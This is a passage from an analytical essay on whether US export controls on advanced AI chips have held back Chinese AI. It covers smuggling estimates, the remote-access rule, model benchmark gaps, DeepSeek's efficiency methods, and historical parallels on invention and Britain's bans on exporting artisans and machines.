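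Parts of the rule may also be unlawful. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 act lets the Bureau regulate a service that foreigners provide to one another. The Bureau had itself supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which passed the House of Representatives but has not become law. The Bureau now also claims that a 2023 rule already barred some of these arrangements, including exports to data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. According to the National Law Review article, this will surprise many companies in Asia.

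The rule's wording also leaves a gap. The new restriction does not cover a Chinese company that rents a chip in Ohio, because that chip has never been exported. Officials would need another legal basis to stop such rentals, even though the chips are in the only country where American police could physically disconnect them.

### How many chips get through

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The best-known estimate comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security. They put the number smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. They relied on indirect evidence, such as press reports about individual deals, and on assumptions about how much smuggling went unreported. The range is so wide that the controls could have been failing to stop a little smuggling or a great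 deal.

The Financial Times instead examined sales contracts and company filings and interviewed people involved in the trade. It concluded that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025. At an assumed $60,000 a chip, that would be about 17,000 chips, or a rate of 67,000 a year. This is a minimum, because reporters can count only the deals they find. Prosecutors' figures are lower still. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described one network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, some under a false brand name.

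Renting remote access to chips may matter more than smuggling them. Singh cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. These forecasts were made before the November rule took effect. Many participants thought the rentals were legal, so the forecasts should not be combined with the smuggling figures as a measure of crime.

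These estimates partly support both sides. Tens of thousands of processors are harder to hide than a file, and investigators have recovered enough paperwork to trace some of them. But the chips still reached buyers the law was supposed to exclude, and enforcement was limited. For years a single American export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia.

### Megaspeed and the split in Washington

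Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is the most prominent suspected case. It rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, and American agents and Singapore's police inspected Megaspeed's sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry. Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia and perhaps onward, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry.

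By November 2026 the Commerce Department had still not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had supported a listing for months, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*. President Trump suggested that Commerce may have held back to avoid a clash with China during a trade truce.

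The delay mattered in practice because Nvidia could reverse its decision to stop sales, and that decision didn't bind other suppliers. An Entity List entry would have bound all of them. Congress had already given the Commerce Department the power to act, and agents had already been inside the buildings, but a few departments in Washington had not agreed among themselves.

The split then affected the November rule, which the Bureau has to administer. The Bureau's announcement said the rule had been written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called this distancing unprecedented. Data centre operators who doubt that the Bureau supports the rule may be slower to give up Chinese customers, and Malaysian officials may wonder how long the policy will last.

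### China's counter-controls

China can exploit chokepoints too. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets and many electronic parts. In April 2025, after sharp American tariff increases, it began requiring licences to export seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. Within weeks carmakers ran short, and Ford halted production at a Chicago plant. The United States answered in May by restricting sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted those restrictions in July as part of an agreement to resume rare earth shipments.

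On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed organisations. Ten days later China announced much broader rare-earth rules. Foreign manufacturers would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the products' value. China would individually review applications connected with the most advanced chips. Like the American rules, China's would apply to goods made abroad, in this case those made from Chinese materials or with Chinese technology.

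A month later, China suspended its October rules for a year but kept the licences it had introduced in April. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) also suspended its ownership rule, until 9 November 2026. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) confirms that Bessent had announced this suspension as part of the trade negotiations, and that it covered companies worldwide.

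Rare earths are fairly common in the ground, but China dominates the supply because it built refineries, trained people to run them and accepted the pollution, while other countries let their own industries shrink. It could use that position as a threat only after it had an export-control law and a ministry able to process licences, which closely fits Farrell and Newman's account. The threat also limits American control of chips, because a government that fears retaliation may not use its controls, or may trade them away.

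### Whether law grips a machine better than an idea

Advocates of the chip view can accept nearly all of this history and still argue that every form of control needs law, and that the same law works much better on a scarce machine than on an idea.

A leak of chips does less damage than a leak of model weights. Suppose ten foreign labs want something that a government is withholding, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting past the controls. If they want chips, on average one lab gets its order and nine get nothing. If they want a model's weights, the first lab to succeed can copy the file for the others, so there is about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that all ten could get it. Officials can also correct a mistake after chips have been delivered, which they can't do once a model has been downloaded.

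This reply explains why governments that want to restrict AI have focused on hardware. It also refutes any version of the social-structure view in which lawmakers could control any input equally well if they chose to. But chips are controllable only partly because they are physical. Laptops are physical too, and no government could keep them from China, because many firms in many countries can make them. Advanced chips are easier to control because only a few firms can supply them and those firms' governments have mostly cooperated.

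The reply also doesn't support the conclusion that whoever controls chips controls AI, because no single party controls chips. The United States can stop a chip shipment from Taiwan only while TSMC needs American tools, and it can stop a chip rental in Malaysia only if somebody there reports it. The White House can also choose to allow a sale rather than block it, as it did with Nvidia's H20.

Using this power can also weaken it. ETV Bharat reports that a Senate bill would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. The United States could probably force some compliance, since current Dutch and Japanese machines contain American parts. But doing so would give the machines' makers a reason to design those parts out of the next generation.

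## Whether withholding chips has held back Chinese AI

China has strong universities, rich technology companies and investors eager to fund AI. It therefore has much of what is decisive according to the social-structure view, but US export controls leave it little legal access to the hardware that matters most according to the chip view. This makes Chinese AI the best available test of the chip view, though a messy one.

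### What each view predicts

A rough calculation gives the lag that the chip view predicts. Developers of leading models have doubled their training compute about every six months, and better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling it every nine. Together these double "effective compute" about every 3.6 months (1/6 + 1/9 = 1/3.6). A lab with half the leader's compute and equally good algorithms would reach each level of capability 3.6 months after the leader. The lag would be about 7 months with a quarter of the leader's compute, 12 months with a tenth and 16 months with a twentieth.

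If the lab could get no more chips, it would still benefit from better algorithms, but it would fall another seven months behind every year. A constant lag therefore suggests that the follower's effective compute is growing about as fast as the leader's. These figures are only rough estimates, because the doubling times come from older trends and real progress is less smooth.

The social-structure view makes the qualitative prediction that results will depend on skill, organisation and funding, and that a country strong in all three will find ways around a missing input or learn to make it. Chinese labs should then do better than one would expect from their chips alone. Countries that can buy any chip, but have weaker research communities or less capital, should do worse than China.

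### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI has compared the two countries' models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that led the index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI later estimated a shorter lag, but it compared open-weight models with closed ones. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average. The leading open models were Chinese, but the comparison leaves out China's closed models. The test is also generous, because an open model counts as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in just 5% of estimates from resampled data. Requiring a higher score outright would make the lag six months. The average difference in score was 8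 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Benchmarks that developers can see in advance may overstate the abilities of Chinese models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses private tests. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model came within two percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three public sets of mathematics problems, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, to be about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

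CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind in April and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap, and that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's private tests are still useful because a developer can't train a model on questions it hasn't seen.

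The UK AI Security Institute has a narrower estimate, covering only cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Decoder, the institute put open models four to seven months behind in 2026, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. The gap can look much larger on a single test. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, scored 32.2% on a test of writing exploits, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. CAISI cautions that its estimate for Kimi K3 comes from that one benchmark of 41 tasks.

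The same model had seemed to show that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models in a comparison of front-end coding, which covers the visible parts of websites. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), because American companies had released newer models.

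Later comparisons also conflict. In The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the best Chinese model only 3% behind in early October, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. At the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 65 for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which lowered Chinese scores somewhat.

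A percentage difference on one benchmark is a poor measure of how many months one model trails another. When nearly every leading model scores above 80%, a few points can represent many months of work or almost none. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI estimate of a six to seven month gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both from late summer 2026. That is consistent with most of the broader comparisons, so a lag of six to eight months is a reasonable estimate for 2026.

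### How much compute each side has

There is no complete count of the AI chips in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, catalogues about 500 large computing clusters. The United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%. The catalogue covers only 10–20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners have become more secretive. If the ratio is five to one, the yardstick predicts a lag of a little over eight months. This comparison supports the chip view.

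It does worse when the comparison is between individual models. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute, in operations | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
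| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, using about one-eleventh of the training compute. By the yardstick, the lag should have been more than 12 months. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4 using less than a hundredth of the compute.

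These ratios probably exaggerate Chinese efficiency. Epoch AI marks the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and the uncertainty intervals on the scores are roughly 8 to 12 points wide. The training compute figures also leave out experiments and failed runs. Still, these errors seem unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy. Researchers may be able to make up for some missing compute, though the table doesn't show how readily they can do so.

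More compute hasn't reliably produced better models within China either. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used three to four times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot's model came out six weeks later and scored slightly higher.

European labs could buy Nvidia's best chips legally, but that was not enough for the French company Mistral to match DeepSeek. Mistral's Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on the version of the index used in Epoch AI's comparison of countries. DeepSeek-R1, released four months earlier, scored 139.3. Mistral also had much less money than the leading American labs, so this comparison can't separate the effects of research skill and funding, but both are part of the social-structure view.

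Chinese labs also rent compute abroad. The Institute for Progress projected that it would make up a quarter of their compute at the end of 2026. If that projection is right, losing the rented compute would lengthen their lag by only about a month and a half on the measure used here.

The effect on leading models could be much larger, because the rented chips are often the newest. The consultant Paul Triolo says in Pak's *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* that some Chinese companies manage with older Nvidia chips and domestic ones, but companies competing at the frontier look for better processors in Southeast Asia. According to Singh, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. US law bars the export of those chips to China. If DePue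 is right, the latest Chinese models are weak evidence of what a lab can do without advanced American chips.

### How DeepSeek got more from its chips

DeepSeek is the usual example of a lab that overcame a shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng founded it with money from his quantitative hedge fund, High-Flyer, and had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by 2023. Several methods made DeepSeek-V3, the lab's December 2024 model, cheap to train.

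The largest saving came from a design called mixture of experts. Most of the network consists of many small sub-networks, and each token, a word or part of a word, passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, that gives

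6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

the same as Epoch AI's estimate. A conventional model of the same total size would have needed 18 times as much. It would also have been more capable, so the real saving is smaller than that.

Another method, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. While a model writes, it stores information about every earlier token to avoid recalculating it. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version and reconstructs what the model needs. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with Liang, puts the memory required at 5–13% of the usual method's. A server can then answer more users at once. DeepSeek also did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers, which take half the space of the usual 16-bit ones.

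DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but had slower connections to other chips because of US law. To compensate, DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers and had the chips send data while they were calculating. This shows that good engineers can work around slow connections, but not that they can do without fast processors.

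News reports often said that DeepSeek trained V3 for $5.6 million. That figure comes from the company's technical report, which gave 2.788 million chip-hours for the main training and assumed a price of $2 an hour. Mynavi News' *中国AIは本当にOpenAIに追いついたのか？* (2026) explains that this was neither what DeepSeek paid nor the cost of all its research. The analyst Dylan Patel guessed that the company had more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, according to ChinaTalk. If he was right, those chips could have done V3's main training in a little over two days, and running them for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $876 million.

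DeepSeek's organisation mattered too. Liang said that multi-head latent attention began as one young researcher's idea and took a team months to get working. Nobody on the team behind the earlier V2 model had returned from abroad, and anyone could use the training cluster without asking permission. Only a company with a large cluster could offer these organisational advantages.

### Two accounts from DeepSeek's founder

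In the July 2024 interview, Liang made two statements that seem to support opposite views. Asked about raising money, he said funding had never been DeepSeek's difficulty and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Asked why Chinese companies rarely attempted original research, he said they lacked confidence and knowledge of how to organise talented people, not capital.

Liang's statements are compatible because the first describes what limited one capable lab at that moment, and the second explains why China had produced so few such labs. He might have said the same about chips and talent to distinguish an input that is scarce this year from a capacity that takes a generation to build.

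Liang also gave an estimate that helps to separate the two. He thought the best Chinese labs needed about twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data. On the yardstick, a fourfold disadvantage corresponds to a lag of about seven months, before counting any shortage of chips. If Liang was right, inferior methods alone could have explained the average gap that Epoch AI measured. But labs find better methods by running experiments, so a shortage of chips may be part of the reason their methods were inferior.

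A second account dates from DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in May 2026. Liang spoke to investors for four hours, and an unofficial transcript later circulated in China. The Low Down, which translated a selection, warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording. The versions differ by a factor of ten on the size of the round. The Low Down gives RMB 50 billion, about $7 billion, of which Liang contributed 40%. That figure is more likely, because a round ten times larger would have been extraordinary for a company hoping to earn a few hundred million dollars from business customers that year.

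In fuller versions, Liang reportedly traced the differences between Chinese and American AI, including the difference in talent, to compute. He put DeepSeek about two years behind, with one-twentieth of the compute available in the United States. In 2024 he had treated the organisation of talent as a separate weakness, but in this account the weakness in talent follows from the shortage of chips. A plausible reason for the change is that researchers learn by running experiments, and the best of them may prefer to work where they can run more.

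The two-year lag he described is also much longer than published measurements. With a twentieth of the compute, the expected lag would be 16 months. He may have been comparing DeepSeek with models that American companies had not yet released, or talking about infrastructure rather than capability. He was also raising money, so he may have had a reason to emphasize a shortage of compute, which investors can at least partly solve.

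Other parts of the transcript suggest that chips don't explain everything. Liang reportedly called the stability of his team the company's core interest. He also said that exploratory research needs ideas but very few chips. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling training data, and he blamed the shortage of good examples on a lack of time, not of chips or money. But in another answer he said the company couldn't afford as much labelling as American labs. These inconsistencies may come from Liang, the transcript or the translation, so no single sentence in the transcript is strong evidence.

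He also argued that Chinese labs had a cost advantage because American labs, with so much compute, had never been forced to take efficiency as seriously. If he was right, the controls would be partly self-defeating. DeepSeek may have been slowed by the shortage but also learned from it to use fewer chips.

### Chinese-made chips

The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that they now have the whole market, which he called great news for them. They can't yet meet the demand.

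Public estimates of Chinese AI chip output are rough and mostly old. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. On paper a 910C is about four-fifths as fast as an H100, so that would be roughly 470,000 H100-equivalents, just over a quarter of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Some of Huawei's supply wasn't domestic, since it included the dies that TSMC had made on Sophgo's orders.

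Nvidia's advantage in the quality of each chip has become larger. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin.

| Specification | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, in quadrillions of low-precision operations a second | 2 | 35–50, depending on the work |
| Memory | 144 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes a second | 19–22 terabytes a second |

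The Huawei chip is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, in 8-bit calculations. Buyers can make up for this by linking more chips together, but that takes more electricity and more chips from factories that already can't make enough.

Software is another difficulty, because most AI code relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and developers have to rewrite or adapt it for Huawei's alternative, CANN. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for the training.

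Running finished models is easier than training them. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quotes an analyst who says Ascend and Cambricon processors can already handle many such tasks. Another analyst in the article says the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck. Even a newspaper with good reason to emphasise China's independence therefore acknowledges that the country still can't replace ASML's best machines.

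According to Singh, DeepSeek plans to try again with Huawei, training its V5 model mainly on Ascend 950 chips and aiming to finish in 2027.

### Training on American models' outputs

Chinese labs can also learn from American models without having the chips that trained them. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains another model to imitate them. If the answers include the steps of the strong model's reasoning, the second model can learn those too. The developer needs only an account with the company that sells access to the strong model, not the model's weights.

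The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in this way. Several Chinese labs deny that this explains their progress. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who has written about distillation at length, also doubts that it is the major factor. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, he is puzzled that American companies can't pull away despite such a large lead in resources.

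If distillation explains much of the progress, the small training budgets of Chinese models are misleading. Part of the compute behind a distilled model was used in an American data centre, and Epoch AI's estimates for the Chinese model don't include it. A lab that relied on distillation would also trail by a fairly constant distance, because it couldn't imitate a model before its developer released it. The gap since 2023 looks somewhat like this, but learning mainly from published research would lead to a similar pattern.

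American developers have begun to make distillation harder. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and that hiding a model's reasoning from customers is another obstacle. If Chinese progress slows while the supply of chips stays the same, distillation probably mattered more than Lambert thinks. But the US government tightened the rules on renting chips in November 2026, so a slowdown in 2027 could have either cause.

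### What else blurs the test

Chinese companies stockpiled chips before new rules took effect, smugglers supplied more, and Washington deliberately allowed some sales. The measured gap therefore reflects incomplete and often changing restrictions, and understates the effect of denying a lab all advanced chips.

Published research has the same effect, because a lab can adopt a better method without running the experiments that led to it. Chinese and American researchers borrow from each other. ChinaTalk mentions a former OpenAI employee who applied the training setup from DeepSeek's V2 paper to his own models. As American labs publish less, a Chinese lab has to discover more for itself, and its shortage of chips holds it back more.

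The controls could look more effective than they are, because Chinese labs would probably have less compute than American ones even if the United States sold them everything they could afford. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend RMB 380 billion, about $52 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 alone is about $50 billion. Chinese investors are willing to fund AI. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its stock-market listing in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, according to CAISI, although its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. But the largest American companies can draw on much bigger profits.

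The controls may also have hurt Chinese AI in ways that benchmark comparisons of each country's best model don't measure. A lab can put its best chips into one excellent model and have too few left to run it for customers or to test new ideas. Global Times cites an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026. Serving them takes chips that the labs could otherwise use for research.

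Finally, there is no good baseline. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it can't show whether they widened the gap, and no one can observe how Chinese labs would have done with unrestricted access to chips. The controls probably delayed Chinese models by some months, because most labs short of compute would have made better models with more of it, and Chinese companies have gone to great trouble and expense to get the chips. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that the controls put frontier AI out of China's reach, because Chinese labs have repeatedly matched American models within a year.

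### What would count against each view

The rental rule of November 2026 makes the next two years a better test, and there are early signs that the rule matters. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and says the overall lag could grow to nine months. Global Times cites a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027. Z.ai's delay is stronger evidence than the forecasts, because the company's staff and access to capital had presumably not changed much in two weeks.

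The chip view would be hard to defend if the rule worked, Chinese compute grew much more slowly than American compute, and private tests at the end of 2028 still showed Chinese models only six or seven months behind. By the yardstick, two years without any new chips should add 14 months to the lag. The result would count only if American developers had also blocked most distillation, since Chinese labs might otherwise still be benefiting from American compute.

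If the gap instead grew to a year and a half or more while Chinese labs kept their researchers and funding, that would count against the claim that good institutions can replace a missing input within a few years. A defender of the social-structure view could correctly reply that American law had caused the shortage, but that wouldn't explain why Chinese institutions had failed to overcome it. The view would also be weaker if a Gulf state with plenty of chips but few experienced researchers of its own quickly built a frontier model, particularly if it did so without hiring a foreign team.

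If DeepSeek trains a leading model, V5, on Huawei's chips, its success would show that the United States can't stop China from building such models by withholding American chips. That would weaken Washington's control over Chinese AI. But V5 would still have needed a great many advanced chips, so its success wouldn't show that compute had stopped being a constraint. The Chinese government could then decide which labs got the chips.

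## What invention depends on

Chinese labs would need Nvidia's chips much less if Chinese factories could make equally good ones. To do that at a competitive cost, the factories need lithography machines like ASML's, which no Chinese company can yet build. How soon one succeeds depends on what it takes to invent or reinvent such a machine. On the social-structure view, that takes an organised community of people. But the main ideas behind today's AI were decades old before anyone had hardware fast enough to show that they worked, which suggests that a lack of suitable machines can also hold invention back.

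### Invention, copying and spread

Inventing means working out how to make or do something new, while copying means making what somebody else has already invented. Diffusion is the spread of an invention from its first users through the rest of an economy. Economists now mostly use "innovation" to mean an invention that somebody has commercialised, according to *Innovation Without the Word* (2013). ASML and its partners invented the EUV machine. A Chinese team that takes an ASML machine apart to build another is copying it, and diffusion would follow if Chinese chipmakers installed hundreds of copies.

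Inventing and copying overlap. Most inventions contain little that is new. When inventors built the first telegraphs, they already had batteries, coils and circuits, and mainly added a code and a device for sounding or printing it. Anyone who copies a complicated machine also has to solve again many problems that its inventors solved but never wrote down.

### Discoveries that several people made at once

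In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Scheele and Priestley both discovered oxygen, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both devised a telephone in 1876.

Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that when unconnected people reach the same result within a few years, the cause must be something they share, such as the knowledge, tools and problems of their time. Ogburn also argued that greater natural ability can't explain the growth in inventions, because culture has changed enormously over a period in which human bodies and brains have hardly changed. The psychologist Floyd Allport summarised this argument in *Social Change* (1924). Ogburn thought that inventions accumulate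 somewhat like compound interest, because each one gives later inventors more to work with.

Several entries on the list rest on disputed claims, and the dates for the telescope range from 1558 to 1609. But the pattern doesn't depend on any single entry.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton took the idea further in a 1961 paper and in Merton (1963), *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He thought that several people normally make the same discovery independently. As John Hedley Brooke explains in the London Review of Books, Merton believed that when only one person made a discovery, somebody else would usually have made it soon afterwards. His evidence included scientists' anxiety about being first, which makes sense only if they expect rivals to make the same discovery.

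Merton still thought genius mattered. He counted 32 discoveries by the physicist Lord Kelvin that other scientists also made. It took about 30 of them to match him. On this account, a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries.

Merton also warned that such discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions. Historians know who succeeded, but rarely how many people tried and failed. If a funding agency cut "duplicate" projects and left one team working on a problem, a discovery that had been nearly certain might become unlikely.

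The historian Derek de Solla Price made a similar point with an imaginary orchard. A thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples. The chance that nobody touches a particular apple is (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. On average, 184 apples will have two hands on them, 61 will have three and 15 will have four. These numbers are close to Merton's counts of 179 discoveries with two discoverers, 51 with three and 17 with four. So people could make many simultaneous discoveries and still miss more than a third of what they could have found. In the same orchard, 2,000 people would miss 14% of the apples, and 500 would miss 61%.

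Scientists aren't blindfolded, and Price chose the number of people to fit the data. But in his model the number of discoveries depends on the number of attempts, and lists of this kind leave open whether an attempt needs a trained person, an expensive instrument or both. Ogburn himself counted tools as part of the stock that inventors draw on, and wrote that nobody could have invented the streetcar from the material culture of the last ice age. His list is good evidence that inventors depend on what their society already has, which includes hardware.

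### How organised work suggests machines

Karl Marx wrote in a footnote to *Capital* (1867) that no critical history of technology yet existed, but that one would show how little any eighteenth-century invention was the work of one individual. *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025) traces one explanation of group invention from Adam Smith through the mathematician Charles Babbage to Marx. In this explanation, a workshop first divides a job into simple steps and gives each step to a different worker. Somebody then makes a tool for each step, and finally somebody connects the tools to a single power source to make a machine.

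Babbage, for example, took the plan for his Difference Engine from the way people had organised calculation. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of huge mathematical tables by breaking the work into steps so small that most of his staff only had to add and subtract. Babbage then designed his machine to do the adding.

In *The Function of Socialization in Social Evolution* (1916), the sociologist Ernest Burgess credits most of the great textile inventions of the eighteenth century to working spinners and weavers, among them James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny. Important exceptions were Richard Arkwright, a former barber and wigmaker who patented a water-powered spinning machine, and Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who invented a power loom. Both relied on craftsmen to build their machines.

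### Skill that nobody has written down

Burgess also quotes an account of leather tanning, which tanners had improved for generations using their own judgement, without help from science. They could do the work without being able to explain it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi later called this tacit knowledge.

The sociologist Harry Collins found a modern case in the early 1970s, when British laboratories were trying to build a new type of gas laser that Canadian researchers had announced. The design was in print, but no laboratory Collins studied built a working laser from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had one. Even the builders of working lasers didn't always know which details mattered. Some had kept certain wires short, for example, without realising that the length was important.

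Governments can restrict some technologies much longer than others, partly because some depend on skill that isn't written down. A published program contains nearly everything a computer needs to run it, but a technician needs more than a drawing to polish a mirror. AI research is somewhere in between, since papers describe the methods but often omit the failed attempts and small adjustments that a team remembers. This is one reason a lab such as DeepSeek values a stable staff.

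### Britain's bans on artisans and machines

For well over a century, Britain tried to keep its skilled workers and machines at home. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists the textile laws, which began in 1695. An act of 1718 outlawed recruiting British artisans for work abroad, and acts of 1774 and 1781 banned exports of machinery for the new cotton industry. In 1785 and 1786 Parliament extended the ban to tools for the metal, paper, glass, pottery and leather trades, and in 1799 it applied the rules on recruiting artisans to coal miners.

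Samuel Slater was the most famous emigrant to get past these laws. He had been apprenticed in Derbyshire to Jedediah Strutt, Arkwright's business partner. In 1789, aged 21, he sailed for New York without any drawings or models. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, was already trying to spin cotton by water power. He had bought machines that American craftsmen had built based on English designs, but his workers couldn't get them to spin properly.

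Slater judged the machines nearly useless and built new ones with a local woodworker and a family of ironworkers. When the carding machine, which combs the fibres straight, rolled the cotton into lumps, he worked out that its wire teeth were at the wrong angle. By the end of 1790 the mill was spinning yarn by water power. Slater did this without importing any machines, after Brown had owned some for months without success. Besides his own knowledge, he needed Brown's money, a river and capable metalworkers.

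A single success can't show how many artisans the law deterred. Arkwright patented his machine in 1769, and Americans took 21 years to run one successfully. The War of Independence and a shortage of capital contributed to this delay, and the bans may have too. Officials also seized some machines at the ports.

Jeremy concludes from the Board of Trade's records that the policy became more contradictory and less enforceable over time, despite the ingenuity of the officials who ran it. Skilled workers were hard to identify at the dockside. Jeremy quotes an 1817 letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who had reached Boston with his cutlery tools. When American customs officers asked whether he had taken a false oath to leave England, he answered with the poet Samuel Butler's line that whoever imposes an oath is the one who makes it.

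Parliament let artisans leave freely from 1824 but kept its ban on exporting much textile machinery until 1843, though it licensed some exports. In the years between, a mechanic could legally move to France and build a machine that his employer in Britain could not legally send there. Meanwhile, British engineers were developing machine tools that cut metal accurately with less skill from the operator. A foreign workshop with such tools depended less on finding another emigrant like Slater, because the tools supplied some of the knowledge that emigrants had once brought from Britain.

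### China's attempt to build an EUV machine

Modern governments restrict people as well as machines. Since October 2022 the United States has required its citizens to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. But the Netherlands can stop a shipment more easily than it can stop ASML's engineers from changing jobs. According to Dir.bg's *Бивши инженери на ASML тайно са изградили в Китай прототип на EUV-литограф*, European rules limit how closely ASML can track its former employees, and China's recruits worked using false identity papers.

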